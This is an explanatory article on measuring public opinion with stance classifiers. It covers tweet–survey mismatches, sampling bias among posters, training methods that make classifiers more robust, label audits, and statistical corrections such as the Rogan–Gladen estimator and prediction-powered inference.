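These percentages depend on the sample, because Joseph and colleagues tried to select equal numbers of people from each side. Suppose they had 100 supporters and 100 opponents of vaccination, and labelled the tweets of all the supporters and 43 of the opponents as "for". Then 43 of the 143 "for" labels, or 30%, would belong to opponents, as in the study. But among the survey respondents, supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one. With 300 supporters and 100 opponents, labelled at the same rates, only 13% of the "for" labels would belong to opponents. Measured support would still be 343 out of 400, or 86%, when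 true support was 75%. A classifier that reproduced the human labels perfectly would also give 86%.

The labels missed almost all neutral survey answers (recall was close to zero on all four targets) because the annotators hardly ever felt confident that a tweet's author was neutral. This is partly due to how the researchers coded the survey. They counted people as neutral if they mildly disapproved of all four lockdown measures, or if they were "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated. If these people tweeted a mild opinion, an annotator could reasonably have labelled it as for or against. But even with better coding, a tweet would rarely reveal that its author was undecided, since people who haven't made up their minds have less reason to post.

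### Why tweets and survey answers differ

Joseph and colleagues identify three causes: the passage of time, differences in what tweets and surveys measure, and errors by respondents and annotators.

Timing mattered because many people answered the survey months before they tweeted. Most of the survey answers on masks are from May and June 2020, while most of the tweets came after masks had become a partisan issue in July. Many of the vaccine tweets announced that the writer had just been vaccinated, and some of these people had said earlier in the survey that they would refuse. The survey answer and the tweet could each have been accurate at the time.

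The researchers compared people's answers in different rounds of the survey to see whether the passage of time explained all of the mismatch between tweets and survey answers. Two survey answers from the same person agreed much more often than a tweet and a survey answer did, however long the gap between them. So changes of mind can't account for all of the mismatch.

The tweets about homeschooling show how stance labels and survey answers can measure different things. About 6% of the labelled lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling, and most of these came from exhausted parents. Many of these parents recognised that lockdowns were necessary for public health. The survey asked whether respondents approved of measures such as closing businesses and cancelling large events, whereas the tweets described life under those measures. An annotator who labels such a tweet "against" has correctly recognised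 a complaint, but a complaint about a policy's effects is little evidence of whether the person supports the policy.

People may also feel freer to express some views than others. When labels and survey answers conflicted, the labels consistently leaned liberal. Twitter's users leaned left at the time, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that this may have influenced what people were willing to post.

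Respondents can give a false username or misreport their behaviour, and annotators can misread a tweet. The study can't separate the effect of these errors from the effect of real differences between public and private views.

### What is a fair standard for a classifier?

If people can't agree on a text's stance, it makes little sense to expect a classifier to give the one correct answer. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measured human disagreement while checking GPT-4o's labels. Four graduate students labelled 40 statements from American students' online discussions of proposals such as a wealth tax. They marked each statement as opposing, neutral towards or supporting the proposal. All four agreed on only 15 statements (37.5%), and at least three agreed on 26 (65%). Most disagreements were between neutral and one of the sides, rather than between support and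 opposition.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o or a human rater came closer to the average label of the other raters. They counted opposition as 0, neutral as 1 and support as 2, then left out each of the four raters in turn and averaged the labels of the other three. For example, if those three chose 2, 2 and 1, the average is 1.67, so a GPT-4o label of 2 is closer than a fourth rater's label of 1. Over 160 such comparisons, GPT-4o was closer 36 times and the left-out rater 10 times, with 114 ties. GPT-4o therefore tracked the consensus at least as well as an individual rater did.

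This is encouraging, but the test favours cautious answers. If three raters choose 0, 1 and 2, the average is 1, so a model that answers "neutral" whenever a statement is difficult will do well. The 160 comparisons also come from only 40 statements. Nobody asked the speakers what they meant, so the test measured how well GPT-4o matched other readers, who could all have misunderstood.

Still, a model's agreement with people should be judged against people's agreement with each other on the same texts. The model in the Reddit study of data centres fell somewhat short of this standard because it agreed with the two reviewers less than they agreed with each other.

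Human disagreement also helps interpret labels that change after a small edit. If two of four readers label a post "for" and the other two label it "neutral", a classifier that moves from "for" to "neutral" after a typo has replaced one defensible label with another. If all four readers label it "for", the same change is an error. The text "So much easier for parents!", with a longer school day as the target, is surely closer to the second case, and the typing errors changed its label to the opposite side.

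In an invented example of 100 posts, readers agree on the stance of 40 (the clear posts) and disagree on the other 60 (the disputed posts). Two classifiers each change 10 labels after a harmless edit. The first changes labels only on disputed posts, while the second changes 5 on disputed posts and 5 on clear ones. Both have a flip rate of 10%, but the second has the more serious fault because its flip rate on the clear posts is 12.5%, compared with zero for the first.

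Changes on disputed posts can still shift a study's total, though, if most of them go in one direction.

### Who posts?

Most people say little or nothing about politics online. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram*, about a quarter of American adults use X, and 65% of those users never post. 14% of users share at least some political content, or roughly 3 or 4% of all adults. Across all social media, Verasight's *A majority of Americans don't discuss politics on social media* reports that 8% of adults often discuss politics and 33% do so occasionally.

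In Britain, the share of adult social media users who actively post, share or comment fell from 61% in 2024 to 49%, according to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). Ofcom changed its method between the two surveys, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

People who post about politics also differ from those who don't. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used nationally representative election surveys and weighted Twitter users by how often they said they posted about politics. By this measure, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in 2020. By 2024, Republicans were slightly ahead, a swing of about 50 points, although Twitter users overall still leaned slightly Democratic. A study that labelled political tweets perfectly in both years could have found a huge shift in opinion, when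 much of it came from a change in who was posting. On both Twitter and Facebook, people with the strongest feelings for one party and against the other posted the most.

Comments can be even less representative than posts. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) advertised posts about racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users. People in conservative areas commented more often than people in progressive areas but clicked reactions such as "like" less often. The comments were overwhelmingly negative, so a high number of them did not indicate support.

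In the Reddit study, Koyama and colleagues found about 2.5 times as many posts against data centres as in favour, but the posts against drew 8.5 times as many comments. Weighting each post by its number of comments would make opposition look much more dominant, even though a comment under a critical post may disagree with it.

### What can weighting repair?

Researchers can correct for some of these differences by giving more weight to groups that post too little. Here is an invented example for the congestion charge, with one post per person and perfect labels:

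| Age | Share of posters | Share of residents | In favour, posters | In favour, all residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 40 and over | 20% | 60% | 30% | 45% |

Without weighting, the measured share in favour is

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62

Replacing the posters' age distribution with the residents' gives

0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.46

True support is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.55. The weighted estimate of 46% is too low because older people who post are more hostile to the charge than other older people. Weighting corrects the age distribution but can't correct for differences between posters and non-posters of the same age. Here it makes the estimate slightly worse and wrongly puts supporters in the minority. Also weighting by sex, income or education would help only if these explained why some people post and others don't.

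### Could posts replace surveys?

*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) makes the best case for replacing traditional polls, arguing that a poll based on social media posts can be as valid. The method finds people who have recently posted on X, searching for trending topics as well as politics to include less political users. GPT-4o reads each person's profile and recent posts, then estimates their age, sex, income, ethnicity, past vote and current voting intention. A statistical model estimates how each type of person will vote and weights these estimates by each type's share of the population.

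Cerina tested this on the 2024 presidential election. The final poll, with about 1,050 users, predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), missing only Nevada. Most were easy, since repeating the 2020 results would have gotten 45 right. But PoSSUM also correctly called five of the six states that changed hands, and its average error on state margins was about the same as a typical pollster's.

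Other results were weaker. PoSSUM's 90% intervals contained the true margin in only 61% of the contests. It also underestimated Hispanic voters' shift towards the Republicans by 17.8 points compared with the polling average. Cerina suggests that GPT-4o may have classified some right-leaning Hispanic users as white. If so, weighting would have done little to correct the error, because it relied on the same mistaken classifications. A test of whether PoSSUM could follow changes in opinion during the campaign was inconclusive because there were only five polls to compare. The established pollster YouGov did little better on it.

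It's also doubtful that the result carries over to issues such as a congestion charge. PoSSUM weighted people by their 2020 vote, a very strong predictor of their 2024 vote. Few policy questions have an equally good predictor, or an official result that would expose a wrong estimate. PoSSUM reduces the need to question people during a campaign, but it still depends on earlier surveys, because it took the distribution of past votes partly from a survey of 60,000 people.

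Surveys have a related weakness. Pew Research Center's *Younger and older Americans engage in public life in different ways* (2026) notes that people who take little part in public life may also be less likely to answer surveys. To address this, Pew contacted people several times and let them answer online, on paper or by telephone. A researcher who collects posts can't do the same for people who never posted.

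Joseph and colleagues conclude that stance labels should supplement surveys, and the evidence supports this for most policy questions. Researchers can use surveys to reach people who are undecided or have nothing to say in public, and to ask everyone the same question at regular intervals. Posts show what vocal people are reacting to at a given moment, including things that a survey's designers didn't think to ask about. For example, the lockdown survey had no question about homeschooling, but the tweets showed that it was wearing parents out. A later survey could have asked how many parents felt that way and whether it had changed their view of the policy.

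## Can training make a stance classifier steadier?

Training might reduce the errors that small edits cause, though it can't recover the views of people who never post. But a steadier classifier isn't necessarily better. A good test would check that the label stays the same under edits the classifier didn't see in training, and that it changes when the writer's stance does. None of the methods below has passed both checks.

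### Contrastive training

Contrastive training teaches a classifier to calculate similar lists of numbers for texts with the same stance and different lists for texts with opposite stances. This is meant to keep a text's list similar to those of other texts with its stance, even when the text is misspelt or reworded.

Rajendran and Trabelsi (2023), in *Exploration of Contrastive Learning Strategies toward more Robust Stance Detection*, tried this with DistilRoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, on seven datasets. Their method uses triplets, each with a starting text, a text with the same label and a text with the opposite label. Training tries to reduce this loss:

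loss = max(d⁺ − d⁻ + m, 0)

Here d⁺ is the distance from the starting text to the one with the same label, d⁻ is the distance to the one with the opposite label, and m is a margin, set to 0.5. Suppose the starting text is "The congestion charge has made my street quieter", the text with the same label is "Buses finally run on time", and the text with the opposite label is "Has the congestion charge made my street quieter? No". The opposite-label text is much closer in wording to the starting text, so an untrained model might give d⁺ = 1.2 and d⁻ = 0.4, which makes the loss 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3. If training changes the distances to 0.5 and 1.1, the sum becomes 0.5 − 1.1 + 0.5 = −0.1, so the loss is zero and training makes no further adjustment for this triplet.

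After 20 passes of this training, the researchers trained the model on the stance labels in the usual way. They then edited the test texts with typing errors, the tautology or synonyms, none of which they had used in training. The table gives averages over the seven datasets. "Hard" triplets combine the starting text with a distant text that has the same label and a nearby one that has the opposite label. "Resilience" means relative resilience, which is 100% minus the average loss in score.

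| Training | F1, unedited | Resilience, all texts edited | Resilience, only correctly labelled texts edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.91 | 95.74% | 90.87% |
| Random triplets | 71.30 | 98.09% | 92.39% |
| Two random triplets per batch | 70.11 | 98.19% | not tested |
| Hard triplets | 69.16 | 97.98% | 93.12% |
| Hard and easy triplets | 68.51 | 98.73% | 93.77% |

With all texts edited, the average loss fell from 4.3 points to between 1.3 and 2.0. The steadiest version had the lowest F1 on unedited text, so a researcher would have to trade steadiness against F1.

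The last column is a stricter test because only correctly labelled texts were edited, so gains can't offset losses. It also leaves out the synonyms, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. Contrastive training reduced the loss from 9.1 points to between 6.2 and 7.6, a much smaller proportional improvement than in the other column. All of the improvement comes from two datasets, one of debate posts and one of news articles. Averaged over the other five, ordinary training was slightly steadier than any contrastive version, at 95.8% compared with 95.0% to 95.4%.

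Rajendran and Trabelsi also trained separate classifiers for each of nine topics. When all texts were edited, two of the four contrastive versions were less steady than ordinary training. The three versions given the stricter test did better on it than ordinary training, but some of these test sets are tiny, such as the one on climate change, which has 56 tweets.

The triplets may not account for all of the gains. During the same 20 passes, the model also trained on filling in hidden words in the stance texts, which the ordinary classifier never did. That training could have improved the scores by itself, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

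The researchers assumed that all their edits preserved meaning, but one changes "independent sports" to "stand-alone sports", which probably leaves an opinion about golf intact but slightly changes the claim. More importantly, they didn't test any edit that reverses the stance. They sometimes call the tautology a "negation" attack, but it doesn't negate anything the author wrote. Hard triplets should help with real negations because they separate similar texts with opposite labels, but nobody measured whether they did. The method also requires exactly two labels, which is a serious limitation when most posts are neutral.

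Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Pretrained Stance Bias in Stance Detection*, isolated the effect of a contrastive loss. They hid words unrelated to the target, had the language model T5 fill the gaps, and used an existing stance classifier to label the results. Adding the contrastive loss to training on these texts raised macro F1 from 0.672 to 0.683 on the 2016 competition tweets and from 0.634 to 0.651 on a set of web arguments. These gains are small and were measured on unedited text. Because a classifier supplied the new labels, some of its mistakes may have entered the training data.

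### Swapping targets and discounting the text

Counterfactual methods examine how the label would differ if one part of the input were different. In *SSR*, Yuan and colleagues took each pair of tweet and target and added one pair with a different target and one with a different tweet. They also trained BERT to recognise whether the tweet mentions the target and whether it expresses any stance towards it. For the tweet about Clinton's deleted emails, both answers are "no" when the target is "Atheism", which a classifier can't work out from the tweet alone.

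Three of the same researchers took another approach, called CRAB. Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, added a part to the model that sees only the text. When the classifier chooses a label, it subtracts that part's prediction:

corrected score = score from text and target − score from text alone

Suppose the email tweet, with the target "Atheism", scores 2.0 for "against" and 1.5 for "none", while the text alone scores 1.9 and 0.6. Subtracting the text-only scores leaves 0.1 for "against" and 0.9 for "none", so the label changes from "against" to "none", the correct label.

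Both methods used BERT and the 2016 competition tweets, so their scores are comparable:

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | SSR | CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Tweets without the strongest cue words | 51.7 | 56.1 | 64.4 |
| Unseen target (Donald Trump) | 28.1 | 37.7 | 40.8 |
| Replaced targets | 47.1 | 59.7 | 56.9 |
| Negated targets | 17.4 | 17.6 | 18.0 |

SSR did best on replaced targets, but its training included pairs made in almost the same way as that test. When it was trained without the task of recognising whether a tweet expresses a stance, its score on replaced targets fell to 49.0, close to ordinary BERT's. The result for CRAB is more persuasive, because subtraction without any extra tasks still scored 54.6. Subtraction alone also scored 65.7 on the tweets without strong cue words, slightly better than the full method.

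Neither method helped with negated targets. SSR failed because both of its extra training tasks have the same answers for a policy and its negation, since a tweet that expresses a stance on one also expresses a stance on the other. Other remedies in the comparison did little better. The highest score on negated targets was 25.4, from a general method for reducing bias that lost four points on the original tweets. Kaushal and colleagues had put negated targets into the training data, which teaches the distinction more directly.

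All these tests change the target or select particular tweets. They don't show whether either method would keep the right label after someone misspelt or reworded a tweet.

### Rewriting the posts

Training on rewritten posts can teach a classifier more directly what should and shouldn't affect the label. Suppose a post reads "I'm fed up with traffic, so thank goodness for the congestion charge". It could be rewritten with the same stance as "The congestion charge is a lovely relief from all those cars", or with the opposite stance as "I'm fed up with traffic, and the congestion charge has made it worse". The original and the reversed version both contain "fed up" but have opposite labels, so the classifier can't use that phrase to tell them apart. The rewrite with the same stance shows the classifier that the label can stay the same when the wording and tone change.

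Li and colleagues, who had measured uneven errors in GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, used both kinds of rewrite to correct those models' answers:

1. The large model labels a post and explains its choice.
2. A much smaller model, RoBERTa, reads the post, target, label and explanation, and gives a final label. This is the calibration network.
3. Training adjusts only the network, using human labels for the original posts.
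4. GPT-3.5 writes additional training posts, some with the stance preserved and others with it reversed.

This design works even with commercial models whose weights researchers can't change. The table shows F1 for the 2016 tweets and for debate comments on topics that weren't in the training data.

| Source of the label | 2016 tweets, GPT-3.5 | 2016 tweets, LLaMA-2 | Debate comments, GPT-3.5 | Debate comments, LLaMA-2 |
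|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 73.3 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.3 |
| Network, no rewrites | 70.4 | 71.6 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| Network, stance-preserving rewrites | 71.7 | 69.4 | 77.8 | 77.5 |
| Network, stance-reversing rewrites | 74.1 | 71.3 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Network, both kinds | 76.2 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 79.6 |

Without rewrites, the network made GPT-3.5's labels on the 2016 tweets worse, especially when Li and colleagues tested it on targets from that dataset that it hadn't seen in training. On those targets, GPT-3.5 alone scored 71.5, the network without rewrites scored 61.4, and the network with both kinds of rewrite scored 72.5. The rewrites therefore mostly kept a correction learned on some targets from making labels worse on others. On P-Stance, which has far more training tweets, the rewrites added less than one point when the network had seen the targets in training.

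Stance-reversing rewrites improved accuracy more than stance-preserving ones, but they didn't reliably make the errors more even. On the debate comments, they raised GPT-3.5's recall deviation across tones from 17.3 (the network without rewrites) to 26.5. Adding the stance-preserving rewrites lowered it to 13.3. This makes sense because only the stance-preserving rewrites deliberately changed the emotion while keeping the label.

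Three researchers from outside the project checked 500 of the generated posts and judged that 91% of the stance-preserving rewrites and 89% of the stance-reversing ones had followed the instructions. The training data therefore contained some errors, but evidently not enough to cancel the benefit.

The paper also tests three differently worded prompts. GPT-3.5's own score on the 2016 tweets ranged from 65.4 to 73.3, while the corrected score ranged only from 73.6 to 76.2. LLaMA-2 shows no such benefit, as its own scores ranged over 1.0 point and the corrected ones over 1.3. The paper reports a large reduction in variance for LLaMA-2, but it gives the variance of the uncorrected scores as 3.5, when the variance calculated from those scores is about 0.17. It's unclear whether the paper trained a separate network for each prompt. If it did, the test doesn't show how well a trained network handles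 a new wording.

The main results come from ordinary posts, so they don't measure resistance to typing errors or the tautology. Training on reversed posts should make the network more sensitive to real negations, but higher F1 on ordinary posts can't confirm that. A newer, stronger model would also leave the network fewer errors to correct and more correct labels that it could make wrong.

#### When rewrites make a classifier worse

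Adding reversed posts to the training data can considerably harm a stance classifier. Mbrice (2026), in *Stance Detection in Prediction Markets*, trained RoBERTa on comments from Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Only 194 of the 2,229 comments opposed the outcome in question, so Mbrice used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rewrite favourable comments as opposing ones, then trained the model with none, half (108) or all (216) of the rewritten comments. The table shows macro F1 on real comments.

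| Classifier | No rewrites | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, comment only | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Three labels, comment and market question | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Two labels, comment only | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Two labels, comment and market question | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The rewrites helped the weakest classifier and badly hurt the strongest. Mbrice attributes this to style. Real opponents wrote things like "nah rip", while the generated comments were longer and more grammatical. Some of the generated comments made no sense, such as "To the loser goes the spoils".

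Generating only comments labelled "against" probably made this worse, because a classifier could then learn a new spurious cue, treating tidy, complete sentences as a sign of opposition. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by generating posts with every stance, including rewrites that kept the original label.

The figures are imprecise because the two-label test set has 124 comments, only about 29 of them opposed. Still, giving the classifier the market question raised macro F1 by 0.12 with three labels and 0.14 with two, more than any set of rewrites did. The comments were often too short to interpret without the question.

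A rewrite that reverses a post's stance could also serve as the opposite-label example in contrastive training, since its wording would be close to the original by design. *SALAD* (2025) combines contrastive training with label-reversing rewrites from a language model. Its natural language inference experiments reverse only "entailment" and "contradiction" and leave out the neutral label, so a stance version would still need a way to handle neutral posts.

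### Training on edited copies

The most direct remedy is to add edited texts to the training data with their original labels. A classifier trained on texts labelled "for" that contain "oarents" might handle other misspellings better. No published study appears to have trained a stance classifier on typing errors and then tested it on other edits. According to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, new methods for handling misspellings have become scarce since large language models arrived, probably because experiments on those models are expensive.

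Some evidence on word substitutions comes from tasks other than stance classification. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to give an original text and an edited copy similar lists of numbers. To make the copy, a program finds the word that most influences the contrastive loss and gets possible replacements from BERT. It discards replacements that differ too much in meaning from the original, then picks the one that increases the loss most. It repeats this for several words.

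The training made BERT more robust on four datasets of news, reviews and encyclopedia entries. It helped against four programs that search for harmful word substitutions, three of which had played no part in training. This is some evidence that the benefit extends to unfamiliar substitutions, but it doesn't show that the training would help with typing errors or an added phrase. Training on labelled edited texts also worked better when combined with this method than on its own.

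A similarity threshold also can't guarantee that a replacement keeps the author's stance. Hauser and colleagues found that people rejected most of the substitutions made by programs of this kind. If a substitution changes the stance of a training example but the label stays the same, the classifier learns to ignore a difference that matters. It might then look steadier in a test with similar substitutions, because the test would count an unchanged output as correct even when the stance had changed.

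### Correcting the spelling first

Researchers could instead run a spelling corrector before the classifier. This would probably fix "oarents", and it requires no retraining. But a corrector can miss an error that produces a real word, such as "gate" for "hate", and it doesn't help with the tautology or a faithful paraphrase.

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* notes that people sometimes use unusual spellings deliberately, to add emphasis, express group identity or avoid censorship, and that standardising text can remove dialect features that a task needs. If a corrector replaced one side's slang with the wrong ordinary words, it could lower the classifier's recall for that side while improving it for the other. Before using a corrector in a comparison of groups, researchers would need to check its effect on each group's posts separately, including posts with a real "not" or an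 intentional spelling that conveys the author's view.

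## How can a study check its labels and correct for their errors?

A research team can find out how often its classifier is wrong only by testing it on its own data, because published error rates vary with the model, the target and the posts. If people label a random sample of the posts, the team can also correct its estimate of opinion, even without knowing what causes the errors.

### An audit of the team's own data

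No published guide appears to describe a full audit for stance labels. The table lists six steps for one and shows which follow published guidance and which are inferences from the experiments on small edits.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Draw a random sample of posts from each side, group and period | Published guidance on sampling; dividing by side, group and period is an inference |
| 2. Have people label the sample without seeing the classifier's labels | Published guidance |
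| 3. Edit the posts, sometimes keeping the stance and sometimes reversing it | Published guidance for language tasks in general; its use for opinion estimates is an inference |
| 4. Have other people label the edited posts | Inference |
| 5. Count the changed labels in each direction | Inference |
| 6. Repeat the study's main estimate | Published guidance for other models and prompts; an inference for edited posts |

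#### Sampling and labelling

The team doesn't know the authors' true stances at the start, so it has to sample by the classifier's labels. It can take extra posts with a rare label, as long as it records each post's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Suppose a classifier labels 8,000 posts "for" and 2,000 "against", and people check 200 of each. They find that 180 of the "for" labels and 160 of the "against" labels are correct. Without weights, the recall of "against" seems to be 160 / (160 + 20) = 89%. But each checked "for" label represents 40 posts and each checked "against" label only 10, so the recall is really

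(160 × 10) / (160 × 10 + 20 × 40) = 1,600 / 2,400 = 67%

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, uses weights in this way to estimate its error rates.

The sample also has to be large enough to compare groups. If a classifier recognises 85 of 100 supporters in one group, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 78% to 92%. With 100 supporters in each of two groups, a difference in recall of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

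Form letters need separate treatment because a classifier will probably make the same mistake on every copy. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 public comments on an American proposal about what shops must stock to accept food benefits. They found that 475 were near-copies of nine campaign letters, and removed duplicates before drawing their sample. With that many copies, misreading one letter could produce about 50 wrong labels. An audit should test each letter once but count all of its copies in the estimate.

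Annotators should label the posts before they see any model's answer. In the same study, an annotator named the main theme of 40 comments, then saw the themes that four language models chose, and changed 21 of the 40 labels. Stance leaves less room for interpretation than theme, but the classifier's answer could still influence an annotator who has seen it.

The team also needs to separate the labels it uses to choose a prompt from those it uses to measure errors. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) did this with 251 passages in which scientists discuss whether certain mathematical models describe the brain or are only useful tools. The researchers improved their prompt on 151 passages, checked it on 50 more and kept the last 50 for a final test. Reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.81 on the second set and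 0.76 on the third.

They also found that earlier prompts had hinted at the answer by naming a default label and describing how common each label was. Removing these hints lowered the reliability score by about 0.04. A prompt stating that most posts oppose the congestion charge would have the same fault, because the model could match many of the annotators' labels by answering "oppose" by default.

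#### Editing the posts and repeating the estimate

The stance-preserving edits should copy how people in the dataset write, such as their typos, slang and omitted hashtags. The stance-reversing edits can replace "keeps" with "drops" or add a "not". New readers then label a mix of edited and unedited posts without knowing which are which. If they think an edit meant to preserve the stance has changed it, the team should give the post its new label or leave it out.

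Before counting flips, the team should run the unedited posts through the classifier twice, because some labels may change without any edit. It should then report flips in each direction separately. Suppose typing errors move 12 of 100 favourable posts from "for" to "against" and 2 of 100 opposed posts the other way. The flip rate is 7%, but the effect on measured opinion depends on the net loss of 10 "for" labels, which lowers measured support by 5 points. For edits that reverse a post's stance, the team should instead count the labels that stay the same.

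Finally, the team should repeat its main estimate with the edited posts, first editing both sides equally and then only one side or group. If a reported majority disappears when a tenth of the supporters' posts contain a typing error, the team should tell readers.

Baumann and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis with several models and prompts. Researchers should choose these in advance and report the results from every combination they try. Borderline results need the most caution, because when the human labels gave a p-value just above the 0.05 threshold for significance, the models' labels produced a false positive nearly 70% of the time.

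### What disagreement between models can reveal

Running several models is much cheaper than hiring annotators, and researchers can look for errors where the models disagree. Najera and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium label each public comment as supporting or opposing the proposal. They worded the prompt in five ways and took each model's most common answer. On 150 hand-labelled comments, the models' average accuracy was between 92.7% and 95.6%.

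The models still disagreed about the stance of 80 of the 1,260 comments (6.3%). Because there are only two labels, at least one model must be wrong about each of these comments that has a clear stance. An annotator could read all 80 in an afternoon. Some may have no clear stance, which would be worth reporting.

Agreement is much harder to interpret, because the models can all make the same mistake. The four models' error rates add up to about 24%. Even if three of the four were wrong on every disputed comment, those errors would add up to only 3 × 6.3% = 19%. The rest must come from comments on which all four gave the same wrong label. If the 150 comments are typical, there are about 15 to 55 such comments, or roughly 1% to 4% of the total. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and one person's labels may contain errors, but it suggests that checking only disputed comments would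 miss a substantial share of the mistakes.

Models can also agree because they share a shortcut. Kucuk and colleagues had three models place each passage in one of seven bands and then give an exact score within the band. An early prompt produced high agreement, but 99% of the scores were at the exact middle of a band. In stance classification, the same problem would occur if several models all answered "neutral" whenever a post was difficult.

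A stricter prompt doesn't necessarily help either. When Najera and colleagues gave the models a list of 17 arguments written by experts, all four chose the same theme for 30% of the comments, up from 1% when they could name any theme. But the models matched the human theme label only 41% to 70% of the time, and disagreements about stance rose to 8.7%. The study covers a single proposal, so these percentages may not apply to posts on more polarised topics.

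A team can therefore use disagreement between models to decide which posts people should read first, but to estimate its error rate it needs a random sample that includes posts on which the models agree. Majority voting has the same limitation, whether the votes come from different models or, as in Liu's experiment, from different prompts.

### Correcting the measured share with known error rates

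If a team knows how often its classifier recognises each side, it can work backwards from the measured share to the true one. The measured share was q = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b), where a and b are the recall of "for" and "against". Solving for the true share, p, gives

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

In the earlier example of city residents, measured support was 57% and the classifier correctly labelled 85% of each side. The formula gives (0.57 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60, which is the true share. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for errors in medical tests. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) traces discussion of it back to 1970.

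The formula fails when the error rates are out of date. In the slang example, true support was 50%, but a had fallen from 0.85 to 0.75, so measured support was 45%. A team that still used the old rates would calculate

p = (0.45 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

The correction has moved the estimate further from the truth. Dividing by 0.70 enlarges any error that the assumed rates don't explain, so the 5 points lost to slang become about 7. With the current value of a, the formula would give 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50.

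Researchers who apply the formula to a language model's labels often have to assume constant error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which states this assumption, measured GPT-5.4's accuracy on 164 pairs of items from peer reviews, then used the measured rates to correct the model's labels for 65,704 pairs. *Counting the Uncounted* also repeats its correction for each year to check whether the result holds. A stance study could do the same for each group and period if it has enough human labels to estimate the error rates for each.

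The final interval must also account for uncertainty in the rates. Suppose the city sample contains 10,000 posts, and the team estimated a and b from 100 posts on each side. Treating the rates as exact gives a 95% interval of about 59% to 61%. Including their uncertainty widens it to about 53% to 67%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* accounts for this uncertainty by simulation, drawing new values for the two rates 10,000 times and repeating the correction with each pair.

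The posts used to measure the classifier's error rates have to resemble the rest of the posts in the study. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) warns that researchers can overestimate a test's sensitivity, and so underestimate how common an infection is, if they check the test on cases that aren't typical. A similar error would occur in a stance study that checked its classifier only on posts where the annotators agreed. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90% of those posts on each side, but only 75% of all posts on each side. If true support is 60%, measured support is 55%, and the correction formula raises it only to 56%.

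The formula sometimes gives a negative share, which is impossible, a problem noted in *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024). With b = 0.85, the classifier should label at least 15% of posts "for" even if nobody supports the charge. If the measured share is only 10%, the formula gives −7%. Researchers often replace a negative result with zero, but it may mean that the assumed rates are wrong.

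The correction is also unreliable when an opinion is rare. If 10 of 10,000 posts support a policy and the classifier wrongly labels 1% of the others "for", about 100 false supporters will far outnumber the real ones. A small error in the estimate of that 1% rate would then greatly change the corrected share.

### Correcting with a random sample of human labels

A team can avoid estimating a and b by having people label a random sample of the posts it is studying. It then measures how far the classifier's total is off in that sample and adjusts the total for all the posts by the same amount.

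#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, does exactly this. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the formula for a simple average:

corrected share = classifier's share on the unlabelled posts + average of (human label − classifier's label) on the labelled posts

In the slang example, suppose there are 10,000 posts and people label a random sample of 400. People label 200 of the 400 "for", and the classifier labels 180 of them "for". The classifier also labels 45% of the other 9,600 posts "for". If "for" counts as 1 and "against" as 0, the average difference between the human and classifier labels is (200 − 180) / 400 = 0.05, so the corrected share is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50.

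The new slang appears about as often in the sample as in the other posts, so the sample shows the resulting error directly, even if nobody knows that slang caused it or that the value of a had fallen. By chance, a real sample would usually miss the exact figure by a few points, and the confidence interval allows for that.

How much the classifier adds to the 400 human labels depends on its accuracy. The next table applies the variance formula from Song and colleagues' guide to an invented case where opinion is evenly split and the classifier is equally accurate on both sides.

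| Labels used | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | ±4.9 points |
| With a classifier that is 70% accurate | ±5.5 points |
| With a classifier that is 80% accurate | ±4.5 points |
| With a classifier that is 90% accurate | ±3.3 points |
| With a classifier that is 95% accurate | ±2.4 points |

A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone would, because its errors add more noise than its labels remove. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes a refinement that prevents most of this loss of precision by choosing how much weight to give the classifier's labels. A very accurate classifier halves the margin of error, which would otherwise take about four times as many human labels.

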